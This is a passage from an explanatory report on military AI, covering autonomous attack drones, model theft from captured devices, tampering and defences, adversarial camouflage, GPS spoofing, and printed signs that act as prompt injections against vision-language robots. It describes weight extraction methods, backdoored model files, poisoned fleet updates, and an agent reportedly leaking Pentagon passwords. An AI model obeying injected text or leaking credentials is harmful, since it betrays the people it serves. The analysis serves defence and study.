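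Other U.S. documents point towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 under which future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine cites the speed of war and adversaries' progress as reasons. War on the Rocks adds a reason more closely related to lost contact, which is that U.S. forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

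### How well does machine vision replace the link?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, the number of drones a unit needs on average for one success would fall from five to ten to fewer than two. This fits CSIS's separate finding that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine.

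The figures come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. A success can also mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The improvement is probably real, because the software removes an obvious cause of failure, but the exact numbers deserve some caution.

Another Ukrainian manufacturer was much less positive in May 2025, telling reporters after almost two years of testing that machine vision was still "raw" and worked poorly on the small drones that units use along the front. The drones' cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres, and the software had trouble following moving ones. CSIS gives an average recognition range of about one kilometre in combat. The type of aircraft may explain part of the difference, since the manufacturer said that final-approach guidance normally worked on larger fixed-wing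 drones.

In combat footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. An operator with a working link and enough time might have corrected the error, but a drone that has lost its link goes where its tracking software steers it, even when the software is wrong.

These reports are from 2025 or earlier, and the technology has since spread. Ukraine's defence ministry claims a tenfold rise in successful strikes for 2026, but that figure doesn't show how often the guidance fails.

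In most of these cases, the software takes over after a person has chosen the target. During Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal.

### The V2U and other self-targeting drones

Some drones reportedly go further and select their own targets. Russia deployed the V2U attack drone in February 2025. Just Security says its sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible, and that it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. The description of the drone as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

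In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described a group of six Russian drones with differently coloured wings, which apparently helped the drones recognise one another. Each reportedly carried a three-kilogram warhead and navigated by comparing the terrain with stored images. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in groups of two to six, and no operator had to approve the final strike. The Institute for the Study of War did not name the model, though the description resembles the V2U. In June 2025, the institute judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using such drones at scale.

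The evidence for Ukraine's own self-targeting drones is thinner. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* gives more detail about the claim that Ukraine tested such weapons against Russian soldiers. According to the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten drones that had lost their communications link used onboard AI to find and attack targets. A drone developer stands to benefit from such a claim, and no independent confirmation is publicly known.

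A similar dispute followed a 2021 United Nations report on the civil war in Libya. The report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones being used, with no data connection to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. If a drone had no connection, nobody was steering it at the end, but either a person or the drone's software could have chosen the target.

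### What investigators found at Zaporizhzhia

The drone strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left better evidence. The drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία*, drawing on the New York Times investigation published in August, identifies them as a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of this and other Russian Molniya drones that had hit the city. They found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. About five other drones had flown with the one that killed the civilians, and none had emitted radio signals.

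Radio silence alone would be weak evidence that nobody was steering the drones, because a drone can receive commands without transmitting. The missing antennas are more convincing, especially since the specialists looked at several drones. An explosion might have destroyed the antenna on one, but it is less likely that explosions destroyed the antennas on all of them. Together, these findings strongly suggest that the drones had no one steering them.

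The lack of an antenna doesn't prove that the drone chose its target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need one either. The important evidence for target selection is the software, which the specialists say showed the kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and strike. That conclusion depends on their reading of the code, and no outside laboratory is publicly known to have repeated the analysis. Nvidia described the computers as consumer products for students, developers and start-ups, but that description is little help in assessing the software Russia had put on them.

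Accounts of the operators' instructions also differ. Hindustan Times reported that they had sent the drone towards an area without designating a target. The Insider reports that they had directed it towards a particular petrol station, and that software trained to recognise propane tanks chose a target only in the last part of the flight. People made more of the decision in The Insider's version, but software still picked the object to hit, so the label "autonomous weapon" may fit either way.

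According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there, without reaching its intended target. The deaths therefore aren't evidence that the software recognised the wrong object, but nobody could call off the attack or correct the drone's course. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building, but might then have hit the propane tanks and killed more people.

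Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. It is hard to establish that they were the first, because there were earlier claims about the V2U and a drone is difficult to examine after it explodes.

Defenders can't detect a drone that has no radio by listening for its transmissions, and they have no control link to jam. They have to see or hear it and shoot it down, or find a way to deceive its camera. Without a radio, though, Russian commanders could not have recalled the drone if they had learned that the target was wrong.

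### Offline assistants for soldiers

A language model can also run on a soldier's laptop without a network connection. A mechanic at a remote outpost could use one to search repair manuals and write up faults, even when communications are jammed. Because the laptop doesn't send questions to a distant server, it adds no radio traffic that could reveal the unit's position.

Without a link, attackers also cannot log in to the laptop from abroad, and a hostile instruction in a document cannot immediately make the assistant send files to an outside website. The Claude Code agent that reportedly leaked passwords from a Pentagon network could not have done so from a computer with no connection. For an assistant that needs only manuals and local records, having no link at all may be one of the strongest protections.

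But someone still has to load files onto the laptop. A manual on a memory stick could contain hidden instructions, and the model would read them just as it would from a website. If the assistant can only answer questions, it might give the mechanic the wrong torque for a rotor bolt. If it can also run commands, it might delete the repair records. An offline model is usually smaller than the best data-centre models, and it may be easier to fool.

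The laptop also stops receiving corrections. If the manufacturer discovers that a bolt is unsafe at the old setting, the assistant will keep recommending that setting until someone updates its manuals. A printed manual has the same problem, but its date is on the cover, while a language model's answer may not show how old its information is. The software could display the date of its last update beside every answer.

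Reconnecting brings back some of the danger that isolation removed. An injected instruction that could do nothing at the outpost could send out weeks of stored records once the laptop joins a network. The unit should check the new files and any waiting outgoing messages before it reconnects the laptop. The same precaution makes sense for a vehicle that has spent six hours out of contact, because its operators don't know what happened to it during that time.

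## What can an enemy learn from or change on a captured device?

An enemy who captures a device can copy the data on it, study its AI model and perhaps put altered equipment back into service. How much this helps them depends mainly on what the captured device has in common with those still in use.

An outsider can usually study a model in a guarded data centre only by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs. The owner can limit the number of inputs, make the outputs less precise or close the account. The owner loses these controls when a drone lands behind enemy lines. Enemy engineers can then run its model as often as they like, remove its memory chips and hold a probe against its processor.

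The risk from capture depends on where a model runs, not on whether it acts. A Zvook listening post only reports what it hears, but an enemy who captured one could learn which sounds it recognises. If the post's keys still worked, the enemy might also send false reports to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield map. An enemy who captured a bomber would not obtain the PANDA model that forecasts its repairs, because that model runs in a data centre.

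### What the device holds

| On the device | What it gives away | What the owner can do after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | How the device recognises things, and what would fool it | Train a new model and install it on every device |
| Keys and passwords | Access to radio networks, accounts or encrypted files | Cancel them, if the other devices can receive the cancellation |
| Maps and terrain images | The route or area of operations | Change the plan |
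| Target lists | What the force wants to hit | Warn the units that depend on surprise |
| Logs and video | Launch sites, past flights and faults | Move the crews |
| Program code | Flaws that other devices share | Fix the flaws and send out an update |

Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that the V2U, Russia's self-targeting attack drone, carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin (a small computer for robots), a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and preloaded photographs of terrain, which the drone presumably compares with its camera images. Ukraine could learn from the photographs where Russia meant the drone to fly. UNITED24 Media reports that Russian operators can fly the drone manually over the SIM card's connection, so a captured card might also help the mobile operator find and block similar cards.

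A captured laptop with an AI agent on it could be worse, because it may hold passwords for email or supply systems. The enemy could use the agent's accounts until someone cancelled them, without having to trick the agent with a hidden instruction.

### Copying weights from storage or memory

The easiest way to steal a model is to copy an unencrypted file. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) analysed 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of those, 41% stored their models without encryption.

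Encryption often failed too, because a processor normally has to decrypt a model before using it. The researchers ran apps with encrypted models and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted version. This worked for 66% of the apps. Eighteen of the stolen models were used in 347 apps, so one theft could affect many products. These were phone apps from six years ago, and the figures are weak evidence of how well armed forces protect their drones. But a drone also has to decrypt its model, and an enemy with a working drone can try the same method.

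Engineers can also copy a device's firmware, the built-in software that controls its hardware. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) describes how to do this for three Holy Stone drones. Firmware may reveal how the device checks updates and where it stores its keys.

### Reading weights from a chip's emissions

If storage and memory are well protected, an attacker can try to work out the weights from the processor's electromagnetic emissions. A neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total:

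sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the input, wⱼ is the unknown weight and sⱼ is the new total. When the chip replaces the old total with the new one, some of its bits flip, and the emissions vary slightly with the number of flips. The attacker feeds in many known inputs and records the signal each time. For every possible value of the weight, they calculate how many bits should have flipped. The value whose calculated flip counts best match the recordings is probably correct, and the attacker can then move on to the next weight.

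Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method on two of Nvidia's Jetson computers in *BarraCUDA*. They recovered 9,564 weights and other learned numbers from the first two layers of an image-recognition network on a Jetson Nano, using up to 20 million recordings collected over ten days. They also recovered 316 weights from the first layer on the newer Jetson Orin Nano, using up to three million recordings.

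Extracting each weight from the Jetson Nano took about six minutes of calculation. At that rate, a model with five million weights would take one computer about 57 years, or 1,000 computers about three weeks. The researchers concluded that they lacked the resources to extract a full model but that a state would have them.

That conclusion now looks too pessimistic for defenders. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on BarraCUDA, point out that earlier experiments made the attack easier in two ways. The networks had random weights instead of trained ones, and the attackers used the correct values of earlier weights when calculating the next, so errors couldn't build up.

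Qaiss and colleagues simulated the attack without the advantages of random weights and correct earlier values, using about 12 million recordings and their estimate of BarraCUDA's noise level. They recovered 34% of the first layer's weights exactly and less than 2% of the second layer's, compared with 86% and 76% with those advantages.

Rounding explains part of the difficulty. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 8 is about 8.008. If the running total is 8 and the chip adds 0.002 or 0.003, the result is still 8. Many guesses therefore lead to the same predicted signal, so the attacker can't tell which is right.

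Deeper layers are also harder to recover because their inputs vary less. In a noise-free simulation of an 11-layer network, recovering the second layer took 500 recordings, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 recordings and over $5,000 of computation weren't enough to recover the full model. A state could easily afford that, but it would still need a better method to recover the whole network.

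*Kraken* shows that the measurements are improving. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from the Jetson Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that larger models commonly use, though their test network had only two layers. In an exploratory test, they also detected emissions related to a language model from a desktop graphics processor a metre away, through glass. Detecting emissions from a distance makes little difference for a captured drone, because its captors can put the probe on the chip, but it could matter more for a command-post server that a visitor can get close to.

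An attacker also needs to know the network's structure, and BarraCUDA assumed the attacker already did. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) tried to recover the structure from the emissions of a Jetson Nano. Its graphics processor can run at 920 MHz but was slowed to 76 MHz, which favoured the attacker. If the developer started from a free model such as YOLOv8, the enemy may be able to look up the structure.

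For now, the encryption key is probably a better target than the weights. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, fewer than ten perfect recordings were enough to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method, while recovering the weights of even an eight-layer network took 5,000. A real chip may specially protect its keys, but an attacker who recovered the key that decrypts the model file would get every weight at once.

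### Why one set of weights helps against every copy

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how to fool it instead of guessing. They can take a picture of a tank, work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's score for "tank", and make the changes that lower the score most. Every device with the same weights will give the altered picture the same score, so the attacker can design a disguise on one captured drone and use it against the whole fleet.

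Without the weights, the attacker can train a substitute model and hope that whatever fools it also fools the original. Stealing part of the model makes this more likely. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered in their noise-free simulations and retrained the rest on labelled pictures. They used the resulting model to alter pictures, changing no pixel by more than 5 of 255 brightness levels. The more layers they had recovered, the more often these pictures fooled the original model. The experiment used small digital pictures, so it doesn't show how well paint or netting would work on a real tank.

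An enemy who captures a working drone may not need its model weights. Even if the drone's storage was perfectly encrypted, they could point its camera at one decoy after another until it misidentified one. To prevent this, the device must not run for its captors, which could be achieved by requiring a code before each mission.

Research on defences has concentrated on intellectual property theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 publications on attacks and defences for models that run on devices. Half of the defences dealt with such theft, compared with about a quarter of the attacks. Adversarial inputs made up roughly a third of the attack papers, but no defence paper addressed them. That emphasis makes sense for a company worried about competitors copying its product, but an armed force may be more concerned about an enemy learning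 to hide from its drones.

### What examiners have found in Russian weapons

Ukraine has recovered Nvidia computers from several types of Russian weapon, but most public reports identify only the hardware. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* identifies an earlier Nvidia Jetson model, the TX2, from images of captured and downed drones. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* describes another Jetson in a Geran-2 attack drone. Ukrainian military intelligence listed 97 foreign parts from that drone, but the drone was only "believed" to have target recognition.

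The same agency announced in August 2026 that it had found a Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile, and said the part "may indicate" the use of AI (Levytska, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*). This caution seems right, because a Jetson can recognise targets, compare terrain with stored images or simply process video, and no one can tell from its label which it was doing.

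Examiners must read the software to find out what the computer did, and must copy the weights to obtain the model. Those who examined the Molniya drones that hit Zaporizhzhia seem to have at least read the software, since they identified the kinds of target it had learned to recognise. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that these included petrol stations.

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the Jetson as unencrypted. If that also applies to its storage, and the storage survived the explosion, Ukraine could probably have copied the whole model. No public report says that it did. The examiners' knowledge of the target types doesn't show that they copied the model, because they could have read the types from a plain list of labels. If Ukraine has a copy, it has good reason to keep that secret,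 because it could use the copy to test disguises for petrol stations before Russia changes the model.

The Molniya's camera-and-computer setup had previously appeared only on the V2U, according to TechRadar. If the two drones also run the same AI model, which shared hardware alone doesn't prove, Ukraine could use a captured V2U to prepare defences against the Molniya.

### The loss of the RQ-170

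In December 2011, Iran obtained an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone that had been flying from Afghanistan. Iran said its specialists had taken control of the aircraft electronically. An unnamed Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that they had jammed its communications and then sent false navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if returning to its base. American officials rejected this and blamed a malfunction.

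Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. The drone Iran displayed on television looked largely intact, which fits a controlled landing, but a faulty drone might also have glided down without breaking up. Banners hid its underside, where a rough landing would have left damage.

The two accounts call for different remedies, since better navigation security would prevent a hijacking but not a mechanical failure. In either case, Iran obtained the aircraft, and it later broadcast video that it said came from the drone's memory and displayed aircraft of a similar shape. Outsiders can recognise a copied wing in a photograph but can't tell from it whether Iran decoded the software. The owner of a stolen model may likewise never find out whether the enemy has read it.

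### Tampering before deployment and during repair

An enemy can also alter a device before it reaches the battlefield. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of UAVs* (2021) describes hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits. An untrusted company in a flight controller's supply chain could add one to slow the propellers or leak the controller's encryption keys.

An attacker can also use a hardware Trojan to steal a model without capturing the device. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that targets wireless devices with AI chips and transmits the model's weights over a hidden channel. The researchers demonstrated it in hardware with four models. An attacker would first have to get the altered chip into the device, which is much harder than picking up a crashed drone.

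An enemy could also tamper with a device during repairs. Suppose a drone goes to a contractor for a new camera, and someone there replaces its model file with a backdoored one that ignores any vehicle with a white triangle on its roof. The drone would still pass a quick test. Comparing the file with an approved copy would reveal the change, but not an altered chip. A force that recovers a lost drone has the same problem, because reinstalling the software doesn't remove anything an enemy has added to the hardware.

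A false update could do more harm than one altered drone, because the whole fleet might install it. In *Agentic Edge AI*, Huq and Reyes describe systems in which each device trains on its own data and sends the results to a central server, which merges them into a shared model. An enemy with a captured device and valid keys could send false results to that server, which would be another way to poison the training data.

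There is no publicly confirmed case of someone secretly altering the model in a military device, but states have tampered with other equipment. Israel packed explosives into pagers that Hezbollah then bought, and the pagers blew up across Lebanon in September 2024. They contained no AI, but the operation showed that a state can supply its enemy with large numbers of altered electronics.

Russia's Jetsons may expose it to such an operation. Nvidia says it doesn't sell them in Russia and can't track resales, and Mint reports that how the Russian military got them is unclear. Buying through resellers may help Russia get around export controls, but it also gives more people a chance to alter the computers before they arrive.

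### Protecting a device that may be lost

| Defence | What it stops | Cost on a cheap drone | Does it need a link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Starting altered software | Low if the processor supports it | No |
| Encrypted weights | Reading the model from a removed memory chip | Low, but the key needs a safe place | No, unless headquarters supplies the key during the mission |
| Protected processor area | Copying keys or a decrypted model from ordinary memory | A suitable chip, and often slower processing | No |
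| Automatic erasure | Reading data after capture | Sensors, backup power and some accidental erasures | Only if an operator triggers it |
| Attestation | Letting a device with altered software rejoin a network | A protected key and a system to check the reply | Yes, to whoever checks it |

With secure boot, the processor starts a program only if it carries a valid digital signature from the owner. This stops an enemy from installing their own software, but it doesn't hide anything on the device. The check has to include the model file, or the enemy could still replace the weights. The device should also reject old versions of a program, because one with a known flaw may still have a valid signature.

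Encrypting the model helps only if the enemy can't find the key on the same device. Before launch, a crew could load the key into temporary memory, which is erased when the power goes off. This would cost almost nothing and would protect the model if the battery came loose in a crash, but not if the drone landed intact with its battery still connected.

A protected area of the processor can keep the key away from ordinary programs, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that many studies have found ways around such isolation. The protected area may also be too small for the model, or may not cover the graphics processor that runs it.

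Designers can counter attacks on emissions by adding metal shielding, randomizing the order of the calculations or mixing random numbers into them. These measures add weight or slow the device down, which is a problem for a drone that must react quickly. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) looks at adding such countermeasures to Edge TPUs, Google's AI chips for small devices. When Horvath and colleagues told Nvidia about BarraCUDA, the company recommended that users prevent physical access, which the owner of a lost drone can't do. Since attackers still can't recover a full trained model from emissions, it seems sensible to protect a cheap drone's storage and keys first.

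Automatic erasure is fastest if the device deletes only the key, because the encrypted model is unreadable without it. A switch could trigger this when someone opens the case, though an expert might avoid the switch or cut the power first. Erasing everything whenever a drone loses contact would be risky, since an enemy could disable the drones by jamming them. A timer that starts after the planned end of the mission would be safer.

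In attestation, the network sends the device a random number, and the device signs it together with a digital fingerprint of its software. The number is new each time, so an enemy can't reuse an old reply. A nearby vehicle can do the check if it has an up-to-date list of approved software. But a captured drone will still pass if the enemy leaves its software alone, because attestation doesn't check who has the device.

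The network also has to cancel a captured drone's identity, which is easier if every drone has its own key. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) proposes deriving each key from tiny manufacturing differences in the drone's chip. An enemy with the working drone could recover its key but would learn nothing about the other drones' keys. Once operators detected the capture, the ground station would add the drone to a list, and the other drones would reject it as soon as they received the list.

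### One success among 100 captured drones

An enemy that captures 1% of a force's 10,000 identical drones has 100 copies, so it can risk damaging some while practising how to break into them. If all 10,000 drones share the same key and weights, the enemy needs to break into only one to obtain both.

Suppose each drone also has an erasure system that works 97% of the time, and that the enemy can read any drone whose system fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 remains readable is:

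1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

To bring that chance down to 5%, the erasure system would have to work about 99.95% of the time. That reliability would be hard to achieve on a cheap device that may crash, burn or lose power. If the failures have a common cause, such as a faulty batch of switches, many drones could remain readable.

Giving each drone its own key would limit part of the damage. On average, the enemy would get three usable keys from the 100 drones, and the force could cancel those without replacing the other 9,997. But every drone would still carry the same weights, so the enemy could study the whole fleet's model from one readable copy.

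The force could instead divide the fleet into ten groups of 1,000, each with a different model. If the enemy captured ten drones from each group, the enemy's chance of reading any one group's model would fall to about 26%. On average, the enemy would learn the models used by about 2,600 drones, compared with 9,500 under the shared model. The force would then have to train and test ten models, and a disguise that fooled one might still fool some of the others.

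Replacing the model regularly would also make stolen weights less useful, if the drones could receive the update. A new model trained on the same pictures might have many of the same weaknesses, so the force would need to test it against disguises that had fooled the old one.

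## How can a machine be misled by what its sensors see?

An enemy who has never captured a device can mislead it by changing what is in front of its sensors. Patterns printed to fool image-recognition models have given inconsistent results in tests from the air, so ordinary decoys and false navigation signals are probably the greater threat to today's drones. Written signs have worked far more reliably, but only against machines that use a language model to interpret their camera images.

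### How a small change can flip the answer

A very simple model could judge whether a picture shows a tank by multiplying each number in the picture by a learned weight and adding up the results. A total above zero means "tank". A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, random noise that moves each number up or down by 0.01 typically shifts the total by about 0.004, because the effects mostly cancel. But if an attacker chooses the direction of each change to lower the total, the effects add up and it falls by almost 2. A person would still see a tank, because no number has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range.

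Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to very small changes in much the same way. They can also come to depend on faint textures that happened to separate the labels in their training pictures, and people don't use these to recognise a tank. To find an adversarial input, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, f is the model, L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Training adjusts the model's weights to make L small, while the attacker adjusts the picture instead to make L large. This is much easier with a stolen copy of the weights.

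An attacker on the ground can't edit every pixel of a drone's camera image, so they have to print a pattern that covers part of the scene. The pattern can be easy to see, but it has to work from many positions, in changing light and in colours that a printer can produce. The attacker's software can paste versions of the pattern into many photographs at different sizes, angles and brightness levels, then search for the one that lowers the model's detection score most on average.

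### Printed patterns filmed from the air

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patterns on and around three cars. They filmed the cars on a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Patterns on the car roofs lowered the detector's average score by 66% to 80% on the street and by 25% to 79% in the car park. The setting made a large difference for a stationary white car in sunlight, whose score fell by about 72% on the street but only 25% in the car park.

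A lower score doesn't always hide the car. A score of 0.9 that falls by 25% is still about 0.68, above the researchers' detection threshold of 0.5. The researchers also designed the patterns using full access to the detector and photographs of the same places, both of which an enemy might not have.

Du and colleagues also tried strips of pattern on the ground around the car. These beat the roof patterns in digital tests but did worse outdoors, perhaps because small errors in placement spoil the effect. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found the same advantage for strips in their digital tests. But their outdoor figures are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whose paper they cite, so these figures don't count as a second field test.

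Weather weakens the patterns somewhat. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a roof pattern lowered detection scores by 73% on ordinary pictures and 64% on pictures with simulated rain, snow, fog and other effects. Designing the pattern for such weather made it less effective. But the weather also cut the detector's accuracy on pictures without any pattern from 56% to 34%, so bad weather helps hide vehicles even without a pattern.

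Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested printed patterns designed to mislead object detectors and couldn't find a single frame of their outdoor footage in which one worked as intended. They fixed a pattern four feet square to the roof of a Jeep in the Californian desert, placed others along its route, and filmed 22 sequences by drone, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). In earlier digital tests, their larger pattern had cut one detector's accuracy score from 0.45 to zero, while a random pattern of the same size had cut it to 0.27.

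Size was probably a large part of the problem. One pattern was 160 pixels wide in satellite images that showed 30 centimetres of ground per pixel, so it represented an object 48 metres across, but the printed version was 1.2 metres wide. In a digital example, shrinking a pattern to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect. The desert test doesn't rule out that a better-matched pattern would work, but it shows how much an attacker has to get right. An enemy preparing for an unfamiliar drone would have to guess its height, camera and model.

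Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used simulated flights to separate the effects of viewing angle and height. They placed a two-metre decal on top of each vehicle and counted an attack as successful when the model's outline of the vehicle became too inaccurate. Against a model the attacker had full access to, the decal succeeded in 29% of views within 10 degrees of straight down, 7% of views at 30 to 40 degrees and none beyond 60 degrees. In near-vertical views, the success rate fell from 69% at heights of 19–30 metres to 4% at 50–63 metres, because the camera blurs fine detail when each pixel covers more ground.

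The same team photographed printed decals on toy-sized metal vehicles at distances that imitated those heights. None of the 21 trials within the simulated range succeeded. If the true success rate were 12.1%, the simulated figure they use for comparison, all 21 trials would still fail about 7% of the time. They conclude only that the rate is probably below 13.3%, and warn against applying that limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

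Attackers are less able to predict whether a disguise will work when they do not know which detection model the machine uses. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage clothing against a detector called Faster R-CNN and hid the wearer from it in 93% of digital tests. The same clothing worked 96% of the time against a related detector but only 40% against YOLOv3. A version designed against YOLOv8 hid the wearer from the newer YOLOv9 only 14% of the time. The researchers also report success with printed clothes filmed from a drone, but they trained the pattern on views from 2 to 18 degrees of elevation, so it may not work against a drone directly overhead.

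Other results are more favourable to the attacker. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tests patterns that cover whole vehicles instead of only their roofs. In simulation, the patterns worked better from higher angles, where the camera could no longer see the tyres. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports strong effects on most of its model aircraft at different angles and distances. These patterns may be a useful addition to ordinary camouflage, but relying on them alone would be a large risk for an army.

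### Decoys

Much of an optimised pattern's benefit may come from simply covering the vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues found that decals of the same size without such a pattern accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against object detectors. Hartnett and colleagues point out that cheap ways to hide vehicles or create false targets already exist, and that a printed pattern is interesting only if it works better than they do.

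A decoy such as a wooden tank can fool a model by looking like a real tank. Its builder doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the model or have its weights, but it would help to know which objects a drone has learned to attack. For example, the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia reportedly looked for propane tanks, so a defender could put imitation propane tanks in an empty field.

Suppose a force hides ten real tanks among 30 decoys. A drone that can't tell them apart and picks one at random will hit a real tank 25% of the time. An analyst might notice that some of the "tanks" have no tracks behind them, give off no heat or haven't moved for days. If the analyst rules out 24 decoys and no real tanks, 10 of the remaining 16 targets are real, or 63%. The attacker then needs an average of 1.6 drones to hit a real tank, instead of four.

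### False navigation signals

An enemy can also mislead a drone about where it is. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so an attacker who transmits stronger copies of these signals with slightly different timing can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. This is called spoofing. A jammed receiver usually shows that it has lost its position, but a spoofed one may show a false position without any warning. Encrypted military signals are harder to forge, but a cheap drone may have only a commercial receiver.

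A drone can check its reported position against one calculated from its own motion sensors, but the calculated position becomes less accurate over time. A constant error of b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. By then, this check alone couldn't rule out a false position one kilometre from the true one.

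If a reconnaissance drone reports a tank at the wrong coordinates, an analyst may notice that the roads in the picture don't match the map. A false position can cause an autonomous weapon to break the limits a commander set before launch. Software that allows attacks only inside a two-kilometre square will allow one outside it if the receiver wrongly places the drone inside. A drone that finds its position by comparing the ground with stored photographs, as the Russian V2U reportedly does, isn't misled by false signals to the receiver, but snow or smoke could make the ground hard to match.

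Kunertova warns that outside interference with complex AI systems can be hard to tell from a malfunction. Spoofing makes this harder because the receiver's log may contain only plausible positions. American and Iranian accounts differ on whether interference or a malfunction caused the loss of the RQ-170 drone.

### Signs that act as instructions

Some experimental robots use a model that handles both images and language. The model can describe an unfamiliar scene and choose what to do next, but it also reads any text in view. A sign bearing a hostile instruction can therefore work like a prompt injection in a document.

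In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5. For the first three tasks in the table, they digitally added signs to pictures they hadn't used when designing the signs. For the last two, they printed the signs and placed them in front of a small robot car. Each percentage is how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

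| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a described vehicle from the air | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving a car | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

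In the robot test, another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct decision was to stop. GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision in its written explanation, but then cited the sign and chose to proceed. It had recognised the obstacle, so better object recognition alone would not have solved the problem. In a simulated flight, a drone always chose the safer of two roofs when no sign was present, but a sign on the cluttered roof made it choose that roof in 92% of runs. Signs in Chinese and Spanish could also change the model's answer, so bystanders who cannot read the language may not understand what a sign is for.

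The attackers knew the developers' instructions to the model and could practise on it beforehand. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are better at resisting hostile text in documents, so the success rates might be lower today. Most small military drones don't run a language model, so the risk is greater for larger robots, or for drones that send their pictures to a language model in a data centre.

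A robot that ignored all text would be safe from these signs but would also ignore a real warning about a minefield. Burbano and colleagues note that autonomous cars already have trouble with people who direct traffic with signs. They argue that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate for its surroundings and mission. They discuss filters and further training as possible defences but did not test them.

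### Making a model fit on a small chip

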